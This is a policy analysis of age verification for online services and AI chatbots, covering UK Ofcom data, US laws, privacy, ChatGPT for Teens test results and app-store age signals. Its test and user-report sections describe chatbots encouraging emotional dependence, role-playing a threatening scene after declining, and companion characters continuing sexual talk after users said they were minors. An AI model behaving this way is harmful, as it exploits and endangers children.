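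Adults have to be checked too, because a service can't identify under-16s without establishing that everyone else is older. The government expects many adults to avoid a new check on social media. According to its *Fact sheet new rules to protect children online*, an account open for more than 16 years, a linked credit card, or an email address whose owner has already proved their age would be enough. If chatbots had the same exemption, someone with a long-standing Google account might be able to use Gemini without a new check. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so its oldest accounts would not be old enough to qualify until late 2038.

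## What happened when age checks were introduced

Age checks can be much less effective in use than in tests, partly because companies choose their own settings. NIST's main figures for facial age estimation use a challenge age of 25, meaning that a user must be estimated to be at least 25 to pass. Among the 29 UK services that told Ofcom they used facial age estimation, about a third had set no challenge age, and the most common one among the rest was 21. If errors follow a bell curve and average three years, a user aged seventeen and a half has about an 18% chance of passing at 21, compared with 2% at 25.

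The UK has the most evidence on age checks in use. Many pornography, social media and dating services introduced checks there around 25 July 2025, when the Online Safety Act's child-safety duties took effect. Chatbots have had no rollout on that scale, so conclusions about them have to rest on evidence from these other services.

### Six months of checks in the UK

For its July 2026 report, Ofcom used its legal powers to demand information from 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services. Between July and December 2025, these 32 services completed over 69 million age checks, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The total excludes age inference and counts a person who proved their age on five sites five times. Ofcom's sample was not representative, most of the companies' data stopped in November 2025, and some companies have since changed their methods.

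Ofcom also surveyed children aged 8 to 17 who had a social media profile. Among those who remembered being asked to prove their age, the share who had encountered a highly effective method rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* reports that the share who had been asked rose from 41% to 51%. If both sets of figures describe the same group of children, about 10% of that group had encountered a highly effective check before the duties began, and about 22% had six months later.

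The share stayed low partly because five of the nine social media services checked only users who tried to open adult material or features. In any month, between 2% and 5% of their active UK users completed a check. This approach would be harder to apply to a chatbot, because a conversation has no labelled adult section. Unless the company checks everybody at the start, its software has to detect that a conversation is turning sexual and interrupt it.

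### Children on pornography sites

The most direct evidence comes from Ofcom's *Children's passive online measurement pornography services report*. Software on the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 recorded their visits to websites and apps for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. About 8% of the children (about 56) opened a pornography site.

Half of those children opened only sites with age checks. Of the visits, 87% lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met a check, left and tried somewhere else. The other half, about 28 children, reached sites that displayed pornography openly. The children visited 257 sites, 47% of which had no checks. The software could not record whether a child saw pornography.

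Five children visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier phase, before the duties began. Their visits to Pornhub, which introduced checks in July 2025, fell from 122 to eight. But four of the five visited more sites than before, and one 14-year-old boy who had used only Pornhub later visited 25. Five children are too few to estimate an effect, but their visits suggest that a check can deter children from one site and also displace them to services without checks.

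Ofcom estimates that people in the UK visit around 20,000 pornography services, so users can easily move to one without age checks. In June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular services had age checks and another ten blocked UK users. The number with checks had been falling since January, as sites without them climbed the ranking.

Sites also have a financial reason not to introduce age checks. A check typically costs a service about six pence, but checks drive visitors away. Ofcom found that estimated daily visits to some 21,000 adult sites fell by about a third after the duties began, while one site without checks grew from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. Enforcement has had some effect. By July 2026, Ofcom had opened investigations covering 88 adult services, 73% of which then introduced checks or blocked UK users.

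A minor blocked from a large chatbot can also switch to a browser version of the same product or to a small companion app. Talkie's website, for example, stayed open after Apple removed the app. Rauh and colleagues started from a list of just over 130 companion apps, which a regulator could work through far more easily than 20,000 pornography sites. However, a developer can quickly build a new companion on another company's model.

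Open-weight models are the hardest substitutes to control. Their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, and no company can check the age of a teenager who runs one on a home computer. This takes some skill and a fairly powerful machine, so it is probably a more realistic option for a determined 16-year-old than for an 11-year-old.

Displacement could also be weaker for AI companions than for pornography. One pornographic video can easily replace another, but a teenager attached to a particular character usually can't move it, or its memory of their conversations, to a different app. That would discourage existing users from switching, but it wouldn't stop new users from starting on an app without checks.

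### Getting past the check

The four dating services in Ofcom's sample admit only adults and check every user's age. But in December 2025, 12% of UK internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three largest dating apps, the same share as in May, before the duties began. They spent an average of one to four hours on each app that month, longer than they would have if the age check had stopped them.

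The age checks' settings probably explain much of this. Most of the four dating services used facial age estimation without a challenge age, and two had no liveness detection. They have since begun to fix both problems. The December figure comes from only 118 teenagers, about 14 of whom had visited the apps, so a moderate fall since May could have gone unnoticed.

Of the users who had completed a check, the services later identified fewer than 0.04% as under 18. Given the figures on teenagers' visits, this more likely means that the services rarely find the minors they let in than that the checks keep minors out.

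Few children admit to getting around age checks. In one survey, 5% of those aged 13 to 17 said they had done so in the past year, and 16% said they knew how. In another, 5% of those aged 11 to 17 had used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country, to reach content or features meant for older people. Ofcom says circumvention appears to be low but warns that children may not admit it to a researcher.

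These percentages also include children who had never encountered an age check. If 22% of children had encountered one and 5% had got around one, close to a quarter of those who encountered a check got around it. The surveys covered different ages, and older teenagers have probably encountered more checks, so the true share could be lower, but it would still be much higher than 5%.

Most services check a user's age once and store the result, so a child can use a parent's account. That is less attractive on a chatbot that saves conversations, because the parent could read them. A child who wants an AI companion is more likely to open a separate account and persuade an older friend to complete the age check.

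### Doubts about age inference

Four of the nine social media services relied first on age inference. Ofcom asked these four how many users they treated as children and compared the answers with Ofcom's own estimates of how many children used each service. In some cases the company's number was consistently lower, which suggests that its model had missed many children.

The comparison is imperfect because Ofcom's estimates included people who were not logged in, while the companies mostly counted accounts. Two of the four companies also said they restrict sensitive material for anyone who is logged out. Ofcom did not publish the size of the gaps or name the services, so the comparison gives no error rate. Ofcom told companies to replace or supplement inference unless they could prove that it worked.

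ChatGPT's age prediction could differ considerably in accuracy, because a child who asks for help with Year 8 homework gives stronger evidence of age than one who scrolls through videos. A regulator could still check it the same way, by asking OpenAI how many UK accounts it treats as belonging to under-18s and comparing that number with surveys of children's use.

### Why exposure to harmful content did not fall

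Ofcom published its *Report on content harmful to children* in October 2026. According to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a timeline of the Act by the law firm Reed Smith, Ofcom found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the duties, and called this "concerning".

An earlier survey by the regulator had found a similar result. The share of those aged 11 to 17 who remembered seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks was 70% in spring 2025 and 73% in November and December. The first round included about 1,400 children and the second about 1,600. If both are treated as random samples, the true change was probably between zero and a rise of six percentage points, so a large fall is unlikely.

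This is consistent with age checks working on individual pornography sites, because most harmful content reaches children in other ways. The survey also covered bullying, violence, hatred and material about self-harm. Our Safer Schools (2026), a UK safeguarding service, cites Ofcom figures in which 35% of those aged 11 to 17 had come across harmful content while scrolling through their feeds and only 1% had searched for it. A check on Pornhub does not stop TikTok from recommending a harmful video. The Act also requires highly effective checks only on services that allow the most serious kinds of harmful content, while services that ban such content rely on moderation to keep it away from children.

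The measure could hide an improvement. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) points out that the measure describes how many children encountered harmful content, not how often each child did. If a child has a one-in-five chance of encountering some on any given day, the chance of encountering it at least once in four weeks is 99.8%. Halving the daily chance would lower the four-week figure only to 95%, although the child would see about half as much.

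Neither result isolates the effect of age checks. The duties began on the same day throughout the UK, so no group of British children remained under the old rules for comparison. The duties also covered moderation and recommendations. Pornhub might have lost some young visitors for other reasons, and exposure to harmful content might have risen further without the checks. Comparing sites with and without checks doesn't solve the problem, because users who leave one group of sites may move to the other.

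For chatbots, an age check that moves a minor to a restricted version helps only if that version behaves differently. Researchers would also need to measure how often and for how long minors talk to a companion chatbot, because asking only whether a child has ever seen something harmful would miss dependence.

### Links to sites without checks

Search engines help children find sites without age checks. In Ofcom's tracking study, 62% of the children who visited pornography sites had reached one directly from a search engine at least once. Chatbots that search the web can provide the same links.

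Ofcom tested traditional search and generative AI for its October report. Reed Smith reports that 20.3% of searches for pornography and 29.8% of searches for gore returned links to sites that appeared to have neither age checks nor a block on UK users. Both figures combine the two technologies, so they don't show whether generative AI did better or worse than traditional search.

As Ofcom had announced in its *Transparency notice*, the researchers used paid developer interfaces, which may filter results differently from consumer products. Tests of ordinary search pages gave much worse results. In spring and summer 2026, Ofcom imitated users who were not logged in and found at least one unprotected site in 90% of general pornography searches on Google and 98% on Bing. Both companies apply stricter settings to users they believe are children, so a child who is logged in may see fewer such links.

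An age check on a general-purpose assistant would not solve this problem, because 13-year-olds are often allowed to use one. The company would have to filter the links. It would also have to filter them in its developer interfaces, since small chatbot companies build their products on these and may not add their own filter.

### What US state laws changed

US states introduced age-verification laws for pornography at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without a law, a comparison the UK lacks. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2023) uses the synthetic control method, which compares a state that has a law with a weighted average of states that don't. The weights are chosen so that the average closely matches the state before its law began. Any later gap between the two is an estimate of the law's effect.

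According to a submission that Ofcom quotes, the study found that the laws may have reduced searches for sites that complied, but "inadvertently strengthened the market position of non-compliant firms". Searches are an indirect measure of use, because people who know a site's address don't need to look it up. Two studies from 2026 used data on visits instead and found the same shift towards non-compliant sites: *Are you 18?* by Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, and *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* by Brown, Davis and Pope.

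These studies are better evidence that age checks cause displacement than anything from the UK. They are weaker evidence about children because search totals don't distinguish children from adults, and adults who dislike showing identification may account for most of the change.

VPNs also exaggerate the law's effect in this comparison, because someone who uses one to appear in another state would look like a lost visitor at home and a new one elsewhere. In the UK, estimated daily users of VPN apps rose from 1.2 million before the duties to 2.2 million, but the data don't show how many were children or why they used them.

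Researchers could study state laws on companion chatbots in the same way if the laws take effect at different times. They would need figures on use by age, including for small apps, or they could mistake users switching apps for a fall in use.

### What checks cost the people who take them

In 2025 a security incident at 5CA, a customer-service contractor for the chat platform Discord, may have exposed images of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. 5CA had used the images to review appeals from users who disagreed with an earlier decision about their age.

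Companies differ in how long they keep such data. One pornography service told Ofcom that its supplier keeps face images and identity documents for up to an hour, while a social media service keeps data for up to 30 days. Two others process face images entirely on the user's phone.

Adults without documents may have no other way to prove their age if facial estimation misjudges it. Many services in Ofcom's sample had no appeals process, and only six could provide the number of appeals they had upheld, so the number of adults these checks wrongly shut out is unknown.

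Checks also reduce anonymity, or at least people fear that they do. One adult told Ofcom's interviewers "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website". Lueks and colleagues point out that age checks forcing people to open an account may conflict with German law, which requires digital services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where feasible and reasonable.

Losing anonymity could be more serious on a chatbot than on a pornography site. A viewing history is embarrassing, but a chatbot may hold months of messages about a user's health, marriage or thoughts of suicide. If the same company stored a copy of the user's passport, a single breach could link those messages to the user's legal name. Chatbot companies therefore have a good reason to let a separate firm check ages.

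### Age tokens and zero-knowledge proofs

Supporters of age checks reply that a service can learn a user's age without learning who they are. Lueks and colleagues argue that European law already pushes designers towards pseudonymous age tokens and away from central databases of identity documents. With a simple token, an issuer such as a bank or government office signs a digital statement that the user is over 18, without giving a name. The user's phone stores the statement, and the chatbot provider checks the signature.

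If the phone presents an identical token everywhere, companies can compare records and recognise the same user. The issuer may recognise the token too. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the phone prove mathematically that it holds a validly signed birth date before the cutoff, without revealing the date or the signature. In a well-designed system every proof looks different, so two companies can't match them.

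These designs answer the objection about anonymity better than they answer the other objections. The issuer still has to see a document or record, so it can suffer a breach, and people who have neither are still excluded. Strong anonymity also makes it harder to notice that one adult has lent a token to twenty teenagers. Designers can tie the token to one phone or limit how often it works, though a child could still borrow the phone.

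Few people have so far chosen digital identity services, the closest available option. Twelve of the 19 pornography services in Ofcom's sample offered them, but only 2% of completed checks used them. One provider dropped the option after a week because users abandoned what it called a "long" process. Take-up might be much higher if people already had proof of age on their phones.

Even a perfect proof of age protects a chatbot user's privacy only during the age check. It can't hide what they type afterwards, and someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a few weeks may well have mentioned their name, school and town.

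## How chatbot companies treat users they take to be minors

Knowing that a user is 14 protects them only if the company then treats them differently. A company can exclude minors, give them a restricted version, or make one version that is safe for everyone.

Excluding minors or giving them a restricted version works only if the company recognises them as minors. A 14-year-old mistaken for an adult gets the adult product. Giving everyone the same version, made safe for minors, works without an age check, but adults lose whatever is unsuitable for a 14-year-old, such as erotic fiction.

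Anthropic excludes minors from Claude, while Google filters Gemini's replies more strictly for signed-in minors. Meta lets teenagers use Meta AI from the age of 13. OpenAI's restricted version of ChatGPT has had the most outside testing.

### How ChatGPT identifies minors

OpenAI puts users in the restricted version, ChatGPT for Teens, if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if its software predicts that they are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the software bases its prediction on the user's stated age, the age of the account, when and how the person uses it, and general conversation topics. The prediction can change, so an account may later move from the adult version to the teen version.

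*OpenAI's New Age Radar* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it errs on the side of caution when its software is unsure of a user's age. But a new user who enters an adult birth date does not necessarily start in the teen version. OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that a prediction can take up to two weeks. Until then, the user gets some added protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens.

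Adults mistakenly placed in ChatGPT's teen version keep their accounts and can appeal through Persona, an outside age-checking company. Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days and gives OpenAI only a birth date or an age prediction. Once Persona verifies a user's age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account. A 15-year-old who persuades an older friend to take the check could therefore turn off age prediction permanently.

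Minors who are in the adult version of ChatGPT by mistake can also ask for a correction. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* tells them to select "I'm under 18" and verify their age. A parent cannot do this for them, and a teenager who prefers the adult version has little reason to do it.

OpenAI concedes that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate on its help page. The best available figure is from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, that the software classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* puts the number of under-18s who use ChatGPT each week at about 100 million. If the 12% applied to all of them, about 12 million would be in the adult version. The true number could be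 lower, because users who say they are under 18 get the teen version whatever the software predicts.

The 12% figure became public because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would write erotica. OpenAI has since postponed that mode indefinitely. The more the adult version allows, the more it may harm each minor misclassified as an adult. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, adults stuck in the teen version, but gives no rate. Meta, Google, Anthropic and Character.AI do not appear to publish error rates for their own methods of identifying minors.

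### What ChatGPT for Teens restricts

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, is a set of instructions, filters and settings within ordinary ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it adds safeguards on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sexual content. Under OpenAI's rules, the model also must not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, imply that it has feelings or engage in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if the role-play isn't graphic.

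Teenagers cannot turn off the filter on sensitive content, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that they can make the chatbot's tone warmer and more enthusiastic. That option fits poorly with the aim of discouraging attachment.

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can also set Quiet Hours, when the chatbot is unavailable, and receive alerts about some conversations that suggest serious danger. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it at any time.

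### Tests with teenage accounts

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026, about half before the launch and half after. Its testers sent most of them from accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s, the worst of five ratings.

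Some of the restrictions worked. ChatGPT refused every prompt that asked for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch. It generally gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm, and it refused to tell a supposed 13-year-old the minimum number of calories to eat.

The filter was weaker when a request was less direct. When a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered as the tester's partner. In another test, it declined to role-play a person threatening to harm herself with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence. It also still talked like a friend. When a tester wrote that their friends were worried about how much the tester talked to the chatbot, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same reply it had given before the launch.

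The institute also tested how ChatGPT responded to teenagers in a crisis. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that responses to 201 of the mental-health prompts should refer the user to a hotline, a professional or another medical resource. In both periods, the testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| ChatGPT's reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
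| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Recommended a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of the three resources | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT missed more than one in four of these referrals after the launch, a figure the institute's summary emphasises, compared with 23% before. The difference was about six replies out of 201, which could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell by more overall, but the change differed greatly by topic. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

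The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the teen version may not have caused these changes. The results are better evidence of how ChatGPT treated teenage accounts in September than of the launch's effects. They also come from the institute's scripts, which contained far more crises than ordinary teenage use would. OpenAI disputes the finding on crisis referrals and told Fried that, in its own larger dataset, more hotline information reached under-18s during the period.

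Parental alerts did badly in the test. The testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. In the wider tests, the institute received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about these topics.

OpenAI objects that a new link takes about three hours to become active and that much of the testing happened within that time. The institute told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. It has not published separate results for those accounts, so the number of clear failures is unknown, though smaller than "more than a dozen". Even so, a parent who links an account in the afternoon could reasonably expect the link to work that evening.

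Break reminders are supposed to limit long use, and they are most directly relevant to dependence. The testers saw two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of one conversation rather than the total time a teenager spends on ChatGPT.

The Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to a group that campaigns on children's safety. According to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the institute's funders include makers of products that it evaluates, but they have no say over the results.

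### A 13-year-old on an adult account

The testers also opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and then behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days and more than 160 chats, they sent about 1,000 prompts on puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually they told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never moved any of the accounts to the teen version.

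If the software missed only 12% of minors, and its errors were independent, the chance of missing even three accounts in a row would be about 0.2%. The 12% figure therefore probably doesn't describe week-old accounts with an adult birth date, which is consistent with OpenAI's two-week limit. The test shows that a child who lies about their age can spend at least a week in the adult version, but it doesn't show that the software would never have caught these accounts.

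OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately requires several signals before it decides a user's age. It has good reason to, since an adult may write "I'm 13" in a story or paste in a child's message. But the company could apply the teen rules to that one conversation immediately and wait for more evidence before reclassifying the account. A real 13-year-old would then get the protections on the first day, with little inconvenience to an adult writing fiction.

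ChatGPT's replies can mention that the user is 13 even when the account has none of the teen protections, so a parent who reads the replies may wrongly conclude that the protections are on.

### Tests of Gemini, Meta AI and Claude

Evidence on the other assistants is older or less detailed. In November 2025 Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teenage accounts and protections where the companies offered them. Its report, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), describes better handling of explicit talk of suicide but failures across other conditions, including eating disorders and psychosis. It rates the use of these chatbots for mental health support an unacceptable risk for teenagers.

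Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* rates Gemini's versions for teenagers and for under-13s "High Risk" and Meta AI "Unacceptable Risk". The ratings cover many kinds of harm, so they can't show how well any one filter works.

### Character.AI after the ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI decided to ban under-18s from open-ended chat, its main feature, and offer them a restricted product for everything else. When it announced the ban on 29 October 2025, it limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day and planned to lower the limit in stages until the ban took full effect on 25 November, according to Fortune (2025). To find minors who had given a false age, it introduced software that guesses a user's age partly from the kinds of characters they talk to, according to Techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*.

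Teenagers could still create videos and streams with Character.ai's characters. They could also use Stories, which the company introduced to keep them on the site, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. A character has fewer chances to turn sexual or become a confidant in a guided story than in open-ended chat.

Internet Matters, a UK online-safety organisation, found that the ban stopped under-18s from chatting with certain inappropriate characters but not from reading their opening messages, some of which contained disturbing scenes. One such character depicted the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A company that blocks minors from chatting with a character also has to hide that character's opening messages.

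Character.AI was bankrupt by October 2026, according to Harrison Dupré's *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026). The company also faced lawsuits from the families of young users, so its bankruptcy doesn't prove that an AI companion company can't survive without teenagers.

### What teenagers write about companion chatbots

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, looked on the discussion site Reddit for the experiences of people who had used a companion for months. Tests with scripted accounts can't show what a companion means to these users.

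The researchers collected 895,600 posts from 260 communities and used keywords to pick out those about attachment, distress or overuse. They then used a language model to identify posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, based on clues such as a stated age or a mention of school. In a trial on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's selections were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have found. The final collection contained 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, which the researchers grouped by topic. They paraphrased the quotations in the paper so that nobody could trace the people who wrote them.

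Some posts describe chatbots that ignored a user's age. One user wrote that a character began flirting during role-play and continued with sexual language and unwanted physical contact after the user said they were underage. Other users wrote that a character they had set up as a parent made the relationship sexual, or that a character they told to stop replied that it would continue. As with the ChatGPT accounts, telling the chatbot an age did not trigger any protection.

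Other posts describe what users lost when companies restricted access. One user wrote that the app had helped them manage their mental health and that they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Another had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. Some accepted limits for younger users and a ban on sexual material, but objected to losing the comfort and creative writing too. When a service put one user in a restricted mode and asked for a face scan, they left for fear of being hacked or identified.

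Both complaints can be true of the same companion chatbot. It may harass one teenager and comfort another, or do both to the same teenager, and the comfort is part of why it is hard to stop using.

Posts like these can show that something happens and how it unfolds, if the posters are truthful, but not how often it happens. The posters chose to write about their experiences, and the researchers searched for attachment and distress, so teenagers who used a companion for a week and got bored would rarely appear. About 20% of the posts fell under romantic, sexual or gendered behaviour by the characters, but this doesn't mean that 20% of teenage users experience it. Nor can the posts show whether companions cause loneliness or lonely teenagers seek them out. Namvarpour and colleagues say that the study doesn't estimate prevalence and that they could not verify anyone's age.

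### The dispute over excluding minors

Common Sense Media wants companies to bar minors from AI companions altogether. Its founder, Jim Steyer, says that companions are "designed to create emotional attachment and dependency", according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). If attachment is the purpose of the product, filtering sexual content does not remove the main danger. In its assessment of Character.AI, the organisation adds that adolescents are exploring their identities and going through emotional upheaval.

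Since testing ChatGPT for Teens, the institute has extended its call for an 18+ limit to ChatGPT, the most popular general-purpose assistant. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) writes for the institute that the limit should stay until OpenAI can show that its protections work, and warns that OpenAI's marketing of the teen version may give parents false confidence that ChatGPT is safe for children.

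OpenAI replies that teenagers already use AI. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, says that if OpenAI doesn't build a safe place for them, "they're going to go to a less safe model experience". The UK evidence that some children moved to pornography sites without age checks makes this plausible, though OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping young users.

The disagreement turns largely on two quantities. Let *R* be the average harm to a teenager in the restricted version, and *A* the harm to one who uses the adult version or an unprotected substitute. If a share *x* of excluded teenagers stop using chatbots and the rest move to one of those alternatives, exclusion causes less harm than the restricted version when

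*x* > 1 − *R*/*A*.

For exclusion to be better, more than half of the excluded teenagers would have to give up chatbots if the restricted version halves the harm, or more than a tenth if it removes only a tenth. The share would have to be higher still once benefits such as homework help are counted, since exclusion takes those away too. Nobody has measured *x* for chatbots.

Whether excluding minors is the better safeguard may well depend on the type of harm. ChatGPT for Teens reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, so exclusion would add little protection against that. Its friendly manner hardly changed after the launch, so the case for exclusion is stronger if the main worry is dependence. The case is stronger still for companion chatbots, because a homework assistant is still useful without flirtation, but a companion that avoids attachment loses most of its purpose.

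The institute's own test points to a problem with its proposal. Teenagers who now register truthfully get the teen version. If ChatGPT became 18+ and nothing else changed, those who wanted to stay would enter an adult birth date, and the test suggests that they could then use the adult version for at least a week. The institute's answer is for OpenAI to treat everyone as a minor until they verify that they are an adult. If minors were also excluded, every adult would have to pass an age check before using ChatGPT at all, which would reduce privacy and make access harder.

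OpenAI could instead make the teen version the default for everyone and unlock the adult version only after an age check. Children would then gain nothing by lying about their birth date, and adults would not have to prove their age for ordinary tasks such as getting help with a spreadsheet. This approach would protect teenagers only as well as the teen version does.

Some protections don't need to depend on age. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who was not involved in the tests, told NPR that humanlike language from a chatbot is "not OK for kids, probably not for adults as well". An adult in a crisis needs a hotline as much as a teenager does. If a company gave everyone these protections, a mistake about a user's age would matter less.

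Closing a service to minors also harms existing users more than teenagers who have never had a companion, because someone who has confided in a character for a year may lose their main source of comfort. Character.AI gave its underage users 27 days' notice. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that companies support people who leave and let them take their conversations with them. A company could also close registration to minors at once and give existing users longer to leave, but those users would then spend more time with a product it had judged unsafe for them.

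## Whether the app store or the chatbot provider should check age

In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT treated testers posing as 13-year-olds as adults for at least a week because they had registered with an adult birth date. If a parent set up a child's phone, the child's Apple or Google account may already contain the real birth date, and the phone could send a chatbot app a signal at first launch that the user is a minor. Several laws now require such age signals, and companies disagree about whether the app store should check ages for every app or each provider should check its own users.

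### How an age signal reaches a chatbot

The process has five steps where a law like that of Texas applies.

1. Someone creates an Apple or Google account and enters a birth date. For a young child this is normally a parent, who links the account to their own.
2. The store checks the age. Texas accepts any "commercially reasonable" method, as Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas* explains, so the law does not insist on a passport.
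3. When a minor tries to install an app, the store asks the parent for permission. The request has to include the app's age rating, the content behind the rating and what the app does with personal data.
4. Once installed, the app asks the phone for the user's age band.
5. The app applies its own rules for that band, for example by opening the teen version of a chatbot.

Apple's interface for the fourth step is called Declared Age Range. The developer names up to three ages, and Apple returns the range that the user falls into instead of a birth date. If a chatbot's developer names 13 and 18, Apple would report only that a 14-year-old is between 13 and 17. Apple can also indicate whether the age came from the user, a parent, or a stronger check such as an identity document or payment card. By default the family can refuse to share the range, so the app may receive no age range.

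Google's equivalent, Play Age Signals, lets an app check whether the account belongs to a verified adult or is under a parent's supervision. For a supervised account, the app can also see the user's age band and whether the parent has approved recent significant changes to the app. Google forbids developers to use this information for advertising.

An age signal is only as reliable as the check behind it. If an 11-year-old sets up a phone alone and enters an adult birth date that nobody verifies, the signal passes on the false age, and the chatbot provider may trust it more than the same date typed into its own form.

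A chatbot provider that receives an accurate age signal can no longer say it didn't know a user was a minor. Under COPPA's actual-knowledge test, it could hardly deny knowing that a user was under 13 if Apple had just told it so. Other laws, such as the state laws on companion chatbots, still have to determine how a chatbot should talk to a 14-year-old. Where they don't, the provider decides.

### The case for a single check

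Supporters of store-level checks argue that one check can serve every app. Someone who has proved their age to Apple would not have to show a passport to ChatGPT, Character.AI and Replika in turn, and fewer companies would hold passport copies that hackers could steal.

A single check also changes the effect of a mistake. Suppose that any age check wrongly accepts 10% of minors and that a teenager tries five companion apps. If each app runs its own check and the errors are independent, the chance of getting into at least one is

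1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

With one check at the store, a teenager has a 10% chance of passing, and one who passes gets into all five apps. The average number of apps open to each minor is 0.5 whether the store or each app checks age. But a teenager who wants an AI companion needs only one app, so the single check keeps more teenagers from using any companion. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because software from different companies will often mistake the same faces for adults. An adult who wrongly fails the store's check loses access to every restricted app.

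The second premise is that the store already holds the necessary data. This is truer for adults, who may have a credit card or a very old account, than for minors, for whom the store mostly relies on what a parent entered. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Apple and Google, argued in its response to Ofcom that once a parent has appropriately confirmed a child's age, nobody should need to process more of the child's data to establish it (CCIA, 2025).

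boyd, Hargittai and colleagues found that parents sometimes help children get around Facebook's age limit. The Texas system gives parents less reason to do this, because a parent who wants a 12-year-old to have a particular app can approve it and leave the child's true age on the account. With a plain age limit, the parent would have to enter a false birth date, which could remove the child's protections elsewhere.

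Supporters also say that parents would have one place to act. This would help a parent who would otherwise need to learn the settings of several chatbots. But the parent approves the whole app, not a particular use of it. A parent who allows ChatGPT for homework also makes it available to a child who may confide in it at night, and one who allows WhatsApp also allows Meta AI, without necessarily knowing it. Some teenagers also have good reason not to ask for permission. A 16-year-old who wants advice about violence at home might have to ask the person responsible for it.

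### Where store-level checks fail

App stores control downloads, but most chatbots also have a website. ACT (2025), a trade body for app developers that Apple has helped to fund, told Ofcom that keeping a child from installing a social media app does not keep the child from opening the service in a browser. The same is true of companion chatbots with a website, such as Talkie. A provider can reduce the problem by attaching the phone's age signal to the user's account, so that the child also gets the teen version when logging in on a laptop. The provider would still have no age signal for a child who opens a new account on the laptop.

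An app store's age signal describes the owner of the store account, who may not be the person typing. If a 9-year-old uses a parent's tablet, every chatbot on it would receive an adult signal. A provider's own check at sign-up has the same weakness, but the provider can also use age inference afterwards, and may detect that a supposed adult is asking about Year 8 homework.

A download block and a parent's consent both depend on the app's rating, so a wrong rating undermines them even if the store knows the child's exact age. The age signal that the store sends to the provider does not depend on the rating, so a provider that receives "13 to 15" learns that the user is a minor even if the rating is wrong. This makes the signal more useful for chatbots than the download block.

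Store-level laws generally cover all apps, including those that don't need to know a user's age, such as calculators and torches. Apple has objected that the Texas act would make people hand over personal information to download a weather app. Google has objected that store-level laws would send children's age bands to developers with no use for them. An age band reveals less than a birth date, but a child with 60 apps could still be identified as a child to 60 companies, some of which the parent has never heard of. Texas limits this by requiring stores to collect and process only the data needed for the task and to encrypt what they send. A narrower law could let only apps with age-dependent content or features request age bands. Someone would have to decide which apps qualify, though general-purpose assistants certainly would.

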